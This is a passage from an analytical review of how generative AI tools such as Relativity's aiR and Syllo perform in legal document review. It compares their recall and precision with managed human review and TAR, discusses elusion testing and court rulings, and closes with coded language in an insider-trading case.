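| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

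aiR flagged 224 of the 1,000 documents, including 64 of the expert's 73. The managed review selected 120, including 47 of the 73. One document moves recall by 1.4 points, so the decimals in the recall percentages mean little. But the two recall intervals don't overlap, and the gap in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The precision intervals overlap.

In the whole collection, the managed review missed an estimated 1,170 responsive documents and aiR missed an estimated 405. However, aiR flagged about 7,200 documents that the expert would have called irrelevant, compared with about 3,300 for the managed review. The managed review was more accurate overall, with 99 errors in the sample to aiR's 169. But a reviewer who marked nothing responsive would have made only 73 errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

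Keeling attributes the low precision partly to how few of the documents were responsive. The arithmetic partly supports this. The tool wrongly flagged about 17 percent of irrelevant documents. At that rate and the same recall, its precision would be about 56 percent in a collection where 20 percent of documents were responsive. However, Cormack and Grossman point out that the 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and if a smaller share of the rest is responsive, precision there would be worse. At 1 percent responsive and the same error rates, it would be about 5 percent. They also note that responsive documents were far rarer in the 2009 email topics than among the opioid documents, yet the email reviews still achieved precision of 67 percent or more. Most likely, the legal test itself was hard for both the tool and people to apply.

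The saving in hours needs a similar adjustment. In *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, Relativity advertises a 98 percent reduction in review hours, from 1,123 to 18. But the 18 hours produced a list of about 10,000 documents that no person had confirmed, and more than two thirds of them were irrelevant. Keeling says that the tool's broader selection sends more documents to potential human review. At the pace of the managed review, reading the list would take another 250 to 330 hours, which would still leave a large saving, of about 70 or 75 percent. The reanalysis gives little reason to expect that the extra reading would improve the result.

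Relativity also calls the study independent. Keeling's summary appeared on Relativity's own blog, and eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* passed it on, disclosing that Relativity sponsors the site. These ties don't make the numbers wrong. Redgrave's decision to share its data with Cormack and Grossman counts for more than the label "independent", because they developed rival methods and had good reason to look for faults.

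### A quality check that reported 100 percent

In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron (2026) accepts that the generative tool beat the managed review at classifying documents. He finds the managed review's own quality check more interesting. The review team sampled the documents it had set aside, as is standard, and estimated that it had found 100 percent of the responsive material. The expert's random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64 percent.

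This kind of check tests whether a team stopped reading too early. The team stops when few of the documents the software brings up are responsive, then samples the documents nobody has read. If the sample contains nothing responsive, the team concludes that it has found everything.

By Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software brought 71 of the 73 responsive documents (97.2 percent) to a reviewer. The reviewers marked 47 of those as responsive and rejected the other 24. The managed review therefore missed 26 responsive documents, only two of which had never reached a reviewer.

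Even a perfect version of the check would have missed those 24 documents. Someone had read them and marked them not responsive, so they were in neither the unread group nor the responsive group. In the expert's sample, the team had marked 120 documents responsive. If the expert himself had then read every unread document and found the remaining two, the team would have divided 120 by 122 and reported recall of 98 percent. That figure would have been about right for judging whether the team had stopped too early.

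Cameron adds that a wrongly rejected document goes back into the software as training data, which leads it to rank similar documents lower. This can happen, but it probably did limited damage here, since the software still brought all but two of the responsive documents to a reader. However, the reviewers read about three quarters of the collection, so even a random ranking would have brought them about three quarters of the responsive documents. Reviewers had read and rejected most of the responsive documents that were missed, at least by the expert's standard.

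According to Cameron, Keeling's team says that the 64 percent reflects these reviewers and this set-up, and that active learning in general may do better. Cameron replies that this is why validation must cover people and machine together, since a law firm hands over what is left of the software's selection after its reviewers have made their decisions. He argues that lawyers can't meet their duty of reasonable inquiry with a number the tool generates about its own work, whether under Rule 26(g) in the United States or under Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in England and Wales.

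Sampling the rejected documents as well as the unread ones, as the *Broiler Chicken* protocol did in 2018, would fix only part of the problem, because the result also depends on who reads the sample. A colleague with the same briefing as the reviewers might well have rejected the same documents, and the check would still have come out near 100 percent. Someone whose judgment the firm trusts more than the reviewers' has to read the sample, which is expensive at a thousand documents per sample.

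### The expert's second look

The expert also made mistakes. By the published percentages, the sample had about 160 documents that Redgrave had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive. After his blind reading, he reread 151 of them with the tool's reasons and citations in front of him. He changed 10 to responsive, moved 6 to "borderline" and left the other 135 unchanged.

Keeling treats the ten changes as corrections. He argues that the tool identified evidence a capable lawyer had overlooked and gave reasons specific enough to help him reconsider. Keeling stresses that the expert did not simply defer to the tool, since the expert kept his original answer in most cases. If Keeling is right, the tool is useful as a second reader that directs a senior lawyer to particular documents, and the lawyer would reread about 15 documents for each one found. Reading at random among the documents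 the tool had set aside would take about 86 to find one, although that figure relies on the expert's original judgments.

Cameron points out that if the ten changes are corrections, the expert's blind coding missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12 percent. The expert whose coding was used to grade the tool was therefore only about 88 percent complete himself, which matches the tool's score. His miss rate could be higher than 12 percent, because nobody gave him a reason to look again at the hundreds of documents that he and the tool had both rejected.

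The alternative is that the tool persuaded the expert. He saw fluent, well-cited arguments, all for the same answer, and no second expert judged whether he was right to change his mind. Cameron calls this automation bias, but he overstates the evidence when he says the study shows it happening. By his own argument, the study can't show whether the expert was corrected or merely persuaded, and the expert resisted the tool's reasons nine times out of ten. Cameron's objection still holds, because either explanation would account for the ten changes in the tool's favour.

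Redgrave also did not run the test in the other direction, by showing the expert the tool's reasons for rejecting documents he had called responsive. That would have helped show whether he made his ten changes only for good reasons or could also be persuaded by weak ones. But the sample contained only nine such documents, so a proper test would need a far larger sample.

A third possibility is that the expert changed his mind simply because he reread the documents, as people do with or without an AI. The archivist's two sets of judgments overlapped by between 0.6 and 0.8. If the Redgrave expert were equally consistent and again chose 73 documents, a second blind reading of the whole sample would turn up about 8 to 18 that he had rejected the first time. Many of these would be close calls, where the tool would also be likely to disagree with him. This comparison is rough because it assumes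 that a lawyer would be as consistent as an archivist doing a different task, and because the expert reread only part of the sample. Still, rereading alone might have produced about as many changes as the ten he made. To learn what the reasons contributed, Redgrave would have needed to give him some of the 151 documents without them.

Cameron proposes running the experiment in both directions, with a second, independent expert reviewing the first. It would also help to include some documents with deliberately bad reasons attached, to test whether the expert checks the reasons or accepts good and bad ones alike.

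The study's recall figures are rightly based on the original blind coding. Adding the ten documents to the answer key would raise aiR's recall only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, but the key would then favour the tool, because only documents aiR had already flagged could be added. The managed review's recall on the new key could be anywhere from 57 to 69 percent, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had selected. Cameron also reports that Keeling's team counted close calls against the AI.

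These figures all concern labels. Nobody graded the tool's reasons, although they changed the expert's mind, and a document can be responsive for a different reason than the tool gives. Cameron cites Grossman's remark that a citation shows the right document was looked at, but not that anyone understood it correctly. Cameron also notes that the study produced no summaries, chronologies or privilege logs (lists of documents withheld as confidential between lawyer and client). Lawyers already get these from similar software, and no yes-or-no answer key exists for scoring them.

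### Filtered and unfiltered results

In their reanalysis of Redgrave's data, Cormack and Grossman object mainly that the headline comparison counts found documents differently for the two methods. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software brought it up and a reviewer then marked it responsive. With aiR, a document counted as soon as the tool flagged it, with no reviewer filtering the results.

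They therefore compared the methods both ways. Reviewers had eventually coded all 45,004 documents, so the comparison could show which of aiR's selections would have remained if the same people had confirmed or rejected them.

| Recall | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make the final decision (filtered) | 64% | 59.5% |
| The tool makes the final decision (unfiltered) | 97.2% | 88% |

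The generative tool's advantage disappears in both rows. In the filtered comparison, the two methods differ by three or four documents out of 73, which could easily be chance. Cormack and Grossman conclude that aiR is comparable to active learning on this task but not superior.

The bottom row, however, makes active learning look better than it was. Its 97.2 percent appears to count all 34,409 documents that the software had put in front of reviewers. Handing over three quarters of the collection would catch nearly every responsive document, but fewer than one in ten of the documents handed over would be responsive. aiR flagged fewer than a quarter of the collection. Because people coded the documents as the software selected them, this version of active learning would also cost as much as the managed review, which Cormack and Grossman acknowledge would probably make it disproportionate.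 Similarly, in the top row, reviewers would have had to read about 10,000 documents with aiR and 34,409 with active learning for nearly the same recall.

Their stronger case for the older technology rests on two methods they developed themselves. They set the first, continuous active learning, to update its ranking after every coding decision. With reviewers making the final decision, it did better than both Relativity products at every point. The second, S-CAL, learns from a fixed number of coded documents and then sorts the rest without further help. They trained it on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and over 20 trials it roughly matched aiR on average at both of the cut-offs they considered usable. Converting the documents into numerical form took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. They could not compare this with the price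 of aiR because Relativity declined to tell them how much use a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that.

S-CAL can also estimate how many more responsive documents further review would find, which helps a team choose where to stop. aiR offers a strict cut-off and a liberal one, with no principled way to choose between them. This difference matters when a court asks why a party stopped where it did. However, Cormack and Grossman worked on a finished dataset with published results, and they have promoted these methods for over a decade. No team independent of both sides has yet repeated the comparison on a new matter.

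Cameron reaches a similar verdict by different reasoning. Keeling's team argued in their Law.com article, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, that TAR already does well at finding documents on a topic, so the real question for generative tools is whether they can apply a complex protocol to a document's contents. Cameron thinks the study showed something narrower, that a generative tool can be better *at* TAR than one existing set-up. Still, he says people should stop claiming that AI can't apply a complex protocol to a yes-or-no question.

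Cormack and Grossman also object to the answer key. The expert, the reviewers and the lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions each had their own idea of what counted as responsive. If the prompt writer's idea happened to be closer to the expert's than the reviewers' was, aiR would score higher for that reason alone, and the gap in scores would be little evidence about the technology.

The expert's and the reviewers' selections had an overlap score of 0.322, which is about 49 documents in common if each selects 100. The reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert called responsive, and he rejected 61 percent of those they called responsive. The expert's overlap with aiR was 0.275 at the liberal cut-off and 0.421 at the strict one, which leaves out the marginal and error categories. His overlap with S-CAL was 0.361. At the strict cut-off, aiR's selections matched the expert's more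 closely than the reviewers' or S-CAL's did, but aiR could no longer reach 88 percent recall.

An overlap of 0.322 is ordinary by the standards of the earlier studies. It is twice the overlap between the teams in the 2010 merger study and similar to that between the retired analysts. Cormack and Grossman stress that this much disagreement does not prove either side unreasonable. Courts and lawyers widely accept managed review as a reasonable basis for deciding what to hand over. Reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 24 documents that they read and rejected. Some of those rejections were surely mistakes, but others may have been defensible readings of a test that depends on words like "reckless". The study had only one expert, so it can't separate the mistakes from the defensible readings.

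This argument is limited because a firm has to apply some reading of the request, and it normally wants the senior lawyer's. If the contract reviewers read the request differently from the lawyer who signs the response, the firm has a problem even if both readings are reasonable. A firm could therefore treat the expert's coding as the instruction the reviewers should have followed. On that view, they failed to follow it in a third of the responsive documents, and a written prompt conveyed it better. Redgrave could have tested this by revising the reviewers' briefing after a first round, as a prompt writer revises instructions.

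### Who missed which documents

Cormack and Grossman don't set out which responsive documents each side missed, but their percentages allow a rough estimate of how many were missed by one side or by both. The reviewers, who eventually coded everything, recognised 66 percent of the expert's 73 documents. That is one document more than the managed review produced, because it includes the part of the collection that the software had left unread. aiR found 87.7 percent. Its filtered figure, 59.5 percent, is the share that both recognised. The reviewers alone therefore recognised about 6 percent and aiR alone about 28 percent, while both missed about 6 percent.

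| Share of the expert's 73 responsive documents | aiR found | aiR missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found | 59.5% (43 or 44) | 6–7% (4 or 5) | 66% (48) |
| Reviewers missed | 28% (20 or 21) | 6% (4 or 5) | 34% (25) |
| Total | 87.7% (64) | 12.3% (9) | 100% (73) |

Together, the reviewers and the tool found about 94 percent. Each found documents that the other missed, but the tool found four or five times as many of these as the reviewers did. A split that uneven would arise by chance only two or three times in a thousand.

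These figures are uncertain. The table gives ranges because no whole number of documents out of 73 gives exactly 59.5 percent. Cormack and Grossman also don't state which of aiR's cut-offs the 59.5 percent uses. The table assumes the liberal one, because they report the figure alongside the 88 percent, which requires that cut-off. If they used the strict cut-off instead, the liberal one would have shared at least as many documents with the reviewers, and perhaps more. The reviewers could then have added fewer documents, or none, and combined recall would be between 88 and 94 percent. Even if the table's assumption is correct, combined recall could be anywhere from about 85 to 98 percent because the sample has only 73 documents.

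If the reviewers' misses and the tool's had been independent, both would have missed about three of the same documents. They both missed four or five, a difference too small to interpret. There is no sign that the reviewers and the tool largely missed the same documents, but this may not hold in other cases. The opioid litigation received enormous publicity, as Cormack and Grossman point out, and a model that learned about it in training may do better on these documents than on those from a dispute nobody has written about.

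Whether the reviewers raise or lower recall depends on how the firm uses their decisions. If they filter the tool's selections, recall falls from 88 to about 60 percent. If the firm instead keeps every document that either the reviewers or the tool flagged, the same decisions raise recall from 88 to about 94 percent. Precision would then be between 22 and 30 percent, depending on how many of the reviewers' false alarms the tool also flagged.

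Raising recall by those six points would require people to read the whole collection, which would take well over a thousand hours and find roughly 200 more responsive documents out of some 3,300. Reading only part of what aiR set aside would take less time, but its value depends on what the four or five documents found only by the reviewers have in common. They might be short emails, bad scans, or messages that make sense only to someone who has read the previous one. Neither Keeling nor Cormack and Grossman describe these documents.

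## Reports from live litigation and investigations

The opioid files came from a public archive, and no client's case depended on how anyone coded them. Keeling and three other Redgrave lawyers have also tested aiR on a real matter, a closed case in which a company had answered a regulatory agency's subpoena. The final version of Keeling, Mangum and colleagues' *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports 83.9 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision. An advance excerpt had reported 89 percent recall. Redgrave specialises in electronic discovery and uses such tools for its clients, so it benefits if courts accept them.

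### A regulator's subpoena, reviewed again

The team first removed about 6 percent of the documents, which aiR could not process because they had no readable text, too little or too much. It then drew 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from the rest, spread across custodians and document types. The team understood that aiR was using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026.

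Redgrave's lawyers turned the written protocol from the original review into instructions for the tool and tried them on 50 documents. aiR and the original reviewers disagreed on six. Two lawyers who had led the original review sided with aiR on five of these, but they also rejected all eight documents that it had called borderline. The tool was giving too much weight to certain industry terms, so the team added that these terms did not make a document relevant on their own. On a second set of 50 there were ten disagreements, and the tool was right in only four. The team revised the instructions once more and ran them on the full sample. (Sets of 50 are too small to show whether the first revision had helped.)

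The same two lawyers then made the coding decisions against which aiR was scored. Each read half of the 1,600 documents and was told not to defer to the tool or to the original coding, though the article does not state whether they could see either. In the opioid study, Cormack and Grossman worried that the prompt writer's idea of responsiveness might be close to the expert's by chance. Here the team deliberately revised the instructions to fit the two lawyers' decisions. This is the right approach for a firm that wants its senior lawyers' reading applied, but the score then shows only how well aiR follows those two lawyers.

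| aiR's category | Documents | Responsive, by the lawyers' key |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

The headline recall counts only the first row. Of the 90 responsive documents that aiR missed on this count, 69 were borderline and 9 were among the 16 that produced an error. aiR firmly rejected only 10. If the company had handed over the borderline documents unread, recall would have risen to 96.2 percent, but precision would have fallen to 58.4 percent. If a lawyer had instead read the 384 borderline and error documents and judged them all correctly, recall would have been about 98 percent and precision about 87 percent. Even a lawyer who wrongly rejected a third of the responsive documents among those 384, as the reviewers in the opioid study did by the expert's standard,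 would have brought recall to about 93 percent.

Precision would be lower in most collections. More than a third of the documents in this sample were responsive, compared with 7 percent in the opioid sample. At 7 percent, the same error rates would give precision of about 45 percent.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the attorney reviewers, with fewer false alarms. They do not report the reviewers' recall or precision, so readers can't check the comparison. Vanderbilt Law School reports that Keeling conceded that generative AI was not yet an adequate full substitute for human review.

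### Why issue coding went less well

A document can be responsive on any of several grounds, so a tool that misreads one ground may still correctly mark the document responsive because of another. The same misreading is more likely to cause an error in issue coding, where the lawyer wants to know which ground applies.

Redgrave tested aiR on the ten most common issue tags, using the same 1,600 documents. aiR and the original reviewers disagreed about at least one tag on 380 of them. The lead lawyers sided entirely with aiR on 167, entirely with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on the rest. The original coding was therefore not a reliable standard for issue tags either.

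Results varied widely by issue. aiR tagged 93 documents for Issue 1, which covered only 2023, and 17 of those tags were correct. The errors arose largely because aiR read each document's text without the date stored alongside it. On Issue 8, all 50 of its tags were correct, but it missed 11 documents. The article's table appears to have swapped recall and precision for Issue 3. Its counts of 64 correct tags, 36 false alarms and 8 misses give recall of 89 percent and precision of 64 percent. On Issue 5, where much of the evidence was in spreadsheets and charts, aiR tagged 23 documents and the reviewers tagged 57.

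True recall on issues is probably lower than these counts suggest, because the lead lawyers reread only the documents on which the tool and the original reviewer disagreed. If neither had tagged a document, nobody checked it again for issues.

Tara Emory found a similar pattern when she tested aiR for EDRM's *Case Study* (2025). aiR generally did well on issues that called for a nuanced reading of the content, but less well on those that depended on a date or several conditions at once. Her team made up for some of this with ordinary searches. According to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025), the team ran extra searches for one issue, and for two others it had to narrow the results and also search for more.

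Redgrave's tool, aiR, did worst on "workpapers", a mix of forms, checklists and spreadsheets that were very important in the client's industry. The team tried the issue tags on 50 of them and gave up. aiR passed only extracted text to the model, so the model could not see which boxes were ticked. It also had trouble distinguishing what someone had entered in a template from the template's own wording. Many workpapers linked to supporting documents that aiR could not open. The client had attached a cover page to each workpaper to explain it to reviewers, but aiR treated the two as unrelated files.

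Most of these limits come from what the software shows the model, so a better model alone would not remove them, but a different set-up might. The paper suggests merging each cover page with its document and filtering by date before the tool starts.

### How Syllo's agents divide the work

Syllo sells an agentic pipeline meant to overcome some of these limits. Tai, Chivers and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation*, describe how it divides the work among several language models. Some plan the review and choose the next step. Others extract facts from documents, combine findings across documents, write summaries, check quality, or resolve conflicts between models' outputs. Cheaper models do most of the easy work, and more powerful ones handle difficult passages.

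Combining facts across documents could help with an email like the pump engineer's, but the white paper does not name the models or test what any of the jobs contributes.

Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the product. Eleven of the twelve technical contributors work for Syllo, and the twelfth is its research adviser. The practising lawyers come from seven firms that used the system, and one of them advises Syllo on the product.

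In most of these matters, the lawyers did their main work before the agents started. A team at Ballard Spahr spent about three hours turning more than 30 document requests into more than 25 issue codes, and did not revise the codes after seeing how the system applied them to real documents. Lawyers at Outten & Golden wrote 28 codes and redrafted one early in the review because it proved too broad. Two Quinn Emanuel teams added codes as their cases developed. Syllo presents the lack of revision as a strength, but a team that doesn't compare early results with its own reading misses a chance to discover that it described an issue badly.

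In the last ten responsiveness reviews that Syllo had completed, estimated recall averaged 97.8 percent and never fell below 93.4 percent. Estimated recall was 100 percent in four of the ten. Precision averaged 79.7 percent.

In one matter, the firm Royer Cooper Cohen Braunfeld gave Syllo and a managed review team the same set of nearly 16,000 documents. The firm estimated recall of 93.4 percent for Syllo and below 67 percent for the reviewers, who had active learning software and went through several rounds of correction. The reviewers' figure is close to the 64 percent in the opioid study, which makes it more credible. But the white paper does not mention a blind answer key shared by both sides, and it does not give the reviewers' precision.

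### How a sample produces 100 percent recall

These firms estimated recall by sampling the discarded documents, a method lawyers call elusion testing. If the sample contains no responsive documents, the estimated recall is 100 percent, even if the sample is a single document.

Suppose a lawyer reads 1,500 discarded documents and finds none that are responsive. If a share p of the discard pile is responsive, the chance of finding none is about (1 − p)^1,500. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.2 percent, so at 95 percent confidence, up to 0.2 percent of the pile could still be responsive. Lawyers often use a shortcut, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the sample size and gives the same answer.

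In a pile of 100,000 documents, 0.2 percent is 200. What this does to recall depends on how many responsive documents the review found.

| Responsive documents found | Possibly missed | Lowest recall consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 200 | 99.6% |

Having found 1,000 responsive documents, the team can claim recall of at least 83 percent, though actual recall may be much higher. To claim at least 95 percent, it would need to read about 5,700 discarded documents and find none that are responsive. A single responsive document among the 1,500 sampled would lower the point estimate of recall from 100 to about 94 percent, so the result can depend on how a reviewer judges one borderline document.

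The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every responsive document. If the reader wrongly rejects a third of them at random, the pile could contain about 300 responsive documents, and recall could be as low as about 77 percent. Redgrave's opioid review also had a recall estimate of 100 percent, which the expert's sample lowered to 64 percent.

This makes some of Syllo's figures more convincing than others. Ballard Spahr's review marked more than 50,000 of just over 100,000 documents as responsive, with 95.6 percent precision. For recall to be below 90 percent, more than a tenth of the documents marked unresponsive would have to be responsive, and even a sample of a hundred or so would almost certainly reveal that. The firm's recall estimate of 99.4 percent may not be exact, but recall was very probably high if the lawyers judged the sample well.

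Outten & Golden's 100 percent recall is much weaker evidence. Syllo marked 484 of 12,543 documents as responsive. An associate reviewed those 484 and found about 407 responsive, a precision of 84 percent. The associate then sampled the discarded documents and found nothing responsive, but Tai and colleagues do not give the size of that sample. If it was 1,500 documents, recall was at least about 94 percent. If it was 500, recall could have been as low as 85 percent, and if it was 300, as low as 77 percent.

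*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a safer method, although three of its five authors work for Relativity. Qualified reviewers code one random sample of the whole collection without seeing any earlier coding. They then see the earlier coding, recheck each document where it differs from their own, and log every answer they change. With that log, a court or an opponent could calculate recall before and after the reviewers saw the tool's answers.

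An affordable random sample is unlikely to include any one particular document. If the pump engineer's email is among 100,000 discarded documents, a random sample of 1,500 has a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

### What the supervising lawyers checked

Redgrave began with trial runs on sets of 50 documents, and Emory's team began with 10 to 15 examples of each issue, chosen by an expert. Relativity's guide to its aiR tool encourages users to compare aiR's predictions with lawyers' coding. Relativity says aiR keeps the two separate until someone adopts the predictions, which can be done for many documents at once.

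A trial run can show that the tool misapplies an instruction or gives too much weight to a word. It can also reveal mistakes in the human coding, as it did in five of Redgrave's first six disagreements. But a random set of 50 documents has a 60 percent chance of missing a type that makes up 1 percent of the collection. Hand-picked examples help only with types the expert already knows about. A private code word that the team has not yet noticed will be missing from both the examples and the criteria.

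When the lawyers revise the criteria after a disagreement, they can correct old mistakes but also cause new ones. Telling the tool to ignore an industry term removes false alarms, but the tool may then miss an important email that contains little besides that term. Redgrave therefore tested its revised instructions on documents that the tool had not yet seen.

The next check is to read the documents the tool rated as borderline. In Redgrave's sample, a lawyer would have found one responsive document for every five borderline ones read, compared with one for every 60 that the tool had firmly rejected. This check can recover missed documents with little reading, as long as the tool rated them as borderline.

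An insurance case shows how much that middle group can contain. Smith, a marketing manager at the software company Everlaw, describes it in *Am Law 200 Firm Sets a New Standard for AI Performance*. The unnamed firm developed its instructions on a test set of 1,000 documents, then ran Everlaw's tool on about 43,000. The tool sorted them into "Yes", "Soft Yes", "No" and "Soft No". Smith reports "recall" of 93 percent for the No group and only 60 percent for the Soft No group. Recall in the usual sense does not apply to a set of rejected documents. If Smith means the share that the tool was right to reject, 40 percent of the Soft No group was responsive. The firm ran further searches for what the tool had missed.

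The same case shows that a high precision figure can be misleading. Lawyers sampled 456 of the roughly 6,000 documents in the Yes group and found 93 percent precision. But after the firm removed documents about unrelated properties or outside the relevant dates, and added those its searches had found, it had only about 1,000 left to produce. The lawyers who checked the sample had apparently applied a broader test than the firm used to decide what to give the other side.

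In second-level review, a lawyer rereads the documents the tool has marked responsive. At Outten & Golden, this removed about 77 of 484 documents. Such review catches false alarms, wrong tags and citations that don't support the label, but not documents the tool missed. Foley (2025) describes an investigation with Spanish documents and English instructions, in which multilingual lawyers could confirm, by checking the tool's citations, that it had interpreted the cited passages correctly.

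Second-level review can also make a tool look better than it is. Relativity compared two nearly identical cases and reports that reviewers overturned 7.9 percent of aiR's coding decisions and 16.4 percent of people's. The tool may have made fewer mistakes, or the second reviewers may have been more willing to accept decisions that came with written reasons. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may lead reviewers to rely on the model too much.

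Some firms instead used the machine to check people's work. At Mayer Brown, reviewers had already gone through more than 400,000 documents at a cost of over $300,000. Syllo then found more than 50 documents that the reviewers had not escalated and the trial team chose to use in depositions. These made up almost a fifth of the team's most important documents.

Pillsbury checked a human review of more than 78,000 documents in the same way. On one narrow issue, the reviewers had tagged 49 documents, and Syllo tagged only seven of them. Pillsbury's lawyers read the other 42 and rejected the reviewers' tag on every one. On another issue, the reviewers had tagged six documents and Syllo tagged 73. The lawyers agreed with most of Syllo's additions.

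These results suggest that a machine can catch both careless tagging and serious omissions by people, but they don't show how often, because Syllo chose the examples. In all four examples where Pillsbury's lawyers reread the disputed documents, they sided entirely or mostly with the machine. By contrast, Redgrave's lead lawyers went through every disagreement about issues in their sample and sided entirely with the original reviewers a third of the time.

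### Privilege review

Before handing over documents, lawyers remove privileged ones, which are mainly confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Withholding too much deprives the other side of evidence, while releasing a privileged letter may reveal the client's legal strategy.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes using a separate Relativity tool, aiR for Privilege, in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. The tool needs no written prompt. Instead, a lawyer at the firm spent nearly two weeks working out whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was on the client's side or against it. Including an adverse party on an email can destroy privilege, so misclassifying someone could affect the privilege decision on every email where they appear. A reviewer reading emails one at a time might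 not notice that the errors share a cause.

The tool marked documents as privileged too readily, as its maker intends, so the lawyers had to check and correct its labels. They sampled both the privileged and the not-privileged groups, using different signs of privilege to choose what to read. They also had to look more closely at several groups in between: messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and documents that the tool marked as unclear.

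The sampling can reveal both kinds of error, but it could easily miss a rare privileged letter in the not-privileged group. The post doesn't report error rates or the number of corrections. The author made little use of the tool's written reasons and found its categories more helpful for deciding what to check. The firm saved about 75 percent of the estimated cost of having contract lawyers read everything, but the author warns that the per-document charge may make the tool too expensive for very large collections.

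The firm in the Everlaw case was more cautious. Its lawyers read all of the roughly 24,000 potentially privileged documents themselves and used the tool's suggestions only as a preview.

### Failures and court rulings

Detailed accounts of failure are scarce because vendors publish their successes, and a law firm that announced it had missed documents would invite a motion from its opponent. Redgrave did report that it gave up on the workpapers, which is unusual, but the report concerned a closed matter.

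As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled that a production was deficient because a generative tool had missed documents. The closest dispute is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings, then let aiR make the final decisions on responsiveness while people checked samples from each of the tool's categories. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused this request on 30 June 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. She also refused to make LinkedIn run aiR on the files that its search terms had excluded. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* notes that two of the 19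 custodians had about 800 gigabytes of data between them.

The ruling treats generative tools like older forms of TAR. The requesting party must point to a deficiency before it can get an elusion estimate, even though the estimate itself might reveal that documents are missing. The party could look for gaps in the documents it has received, as Ballard Spahr and Quinn Emanuel did with Syllo when they demanded more documents from their opponents. It could also negotiate for an estimate early. Mondaq's *Old Rules, New Tools* advises parties who want such figures to write the requirement into the discovery protocol before the review begins.

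A lawyer who uses AI to look for gaps must check its work too. In *White v. Walmart*, an employment case in Indiana, the plaintiff's lawyer put Walmart's discovery responses into an AI program, which found fault with all of them, and he sent the program's complaints to the court. National Law Review's *Indiana Federal Court Finds You Cannot Rely on AI* reports that Magistrate Judge Tim Baker called this "a perilous shortcut" on 14 April 2026. The judge held that the lawyer had not conferred in good faith, because he had not used his own judgment to narrow the dispute. The judge ordered the plaintiff to supplement her own responses instead.

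## Coded language and missing context

The test engineer who wrote that a batch of pumps was "weeping" was using trade jargon and wasn't hiding anything. But people who fear that investigators may one day read their messages sometimes agree to use ordinary words as code. This code is harder to find than jargon because the writers pick words that an outsider will take at face value. The messages that matter most to an investigation may therefore have the least visible connection to it.

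### The rabbi's surgery

On 6 May 2026, a federal court in Boston unsealed criminal charges against 30 people. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, alleges in *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme Netting Tens of Millions* that over a decade, corporate lawyers took confidential information about nearly 30 mergers and acquisitions from their firms and passed it to traders for a share of the profits. Nicolo Nourafchan, the lawyer at the centre of the case, asserted his innocence of all charges at his arraignment, his lawyer told Law360 (*MA Atty Others Deny Roles In BigLaw Insider Trading Ring*, 2026). Another lawyer, Gabriel Gershowitz, had pleaded guilty in February 2025 (Bloomberg, *Ex-Willkie Lawyer Pleaded Guilty in M&A Insider-Trading Case*). A Dubai-based trader has also pleaded guilty (Law360, *CEO Cops To Conspiracy In BigLaw Insider Trading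 Case*).

The main criminal case is *United States v. Fejal*. According to a parallel civil complaint by the US markets regulator, the SEC (2026), defendants sometimes called tips "flights". "Learning" meant passing on inside information, though it ordinarily means religious study in their community. The date of a rabbi's "surgery" was the date of a deal. In June 2022 Simon Fensterszaub, who had allegedly bought shares in the robot maker iRobot, wanted to know whether Amazon was still going to acquire the company. He asked Gavryel Silverstein, the alleged middleman, "Is he still scheduled for surgery?" Silverstein replied that they were waiting for the doctor to check whether it was still needed.

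Most of the coded messages have a plausible innocent meaning. The SEC's interpretation of them depends on what else was happening at the time.

| Date | Message | What the SEC places beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2020 | "Call me to learn" | Nourafchan had opened confidential board papers on the sale of Momenta Pharmaceuticals that day |
| 19 August 2020 | "the flight took off this morning" | Momenta had announced its sale 12 minutes earlier |
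| 22 August 2020 | "R we donating to rabbi goldstone" | The sender and his brother had both traded Momenta, and the sender had written "5k ready" the day before |
| 19 April 2022 | "When the next flight??" (reply: "The guy is in Morocco") | Travel records place Nourafchan abroad from about 12 to 28 April, partly in Morocco |
| 17 June 2022 | "when the Rabbi's surgery is going to take place" | The recipient had bought 1,200 iRobot shares in the previous two days |

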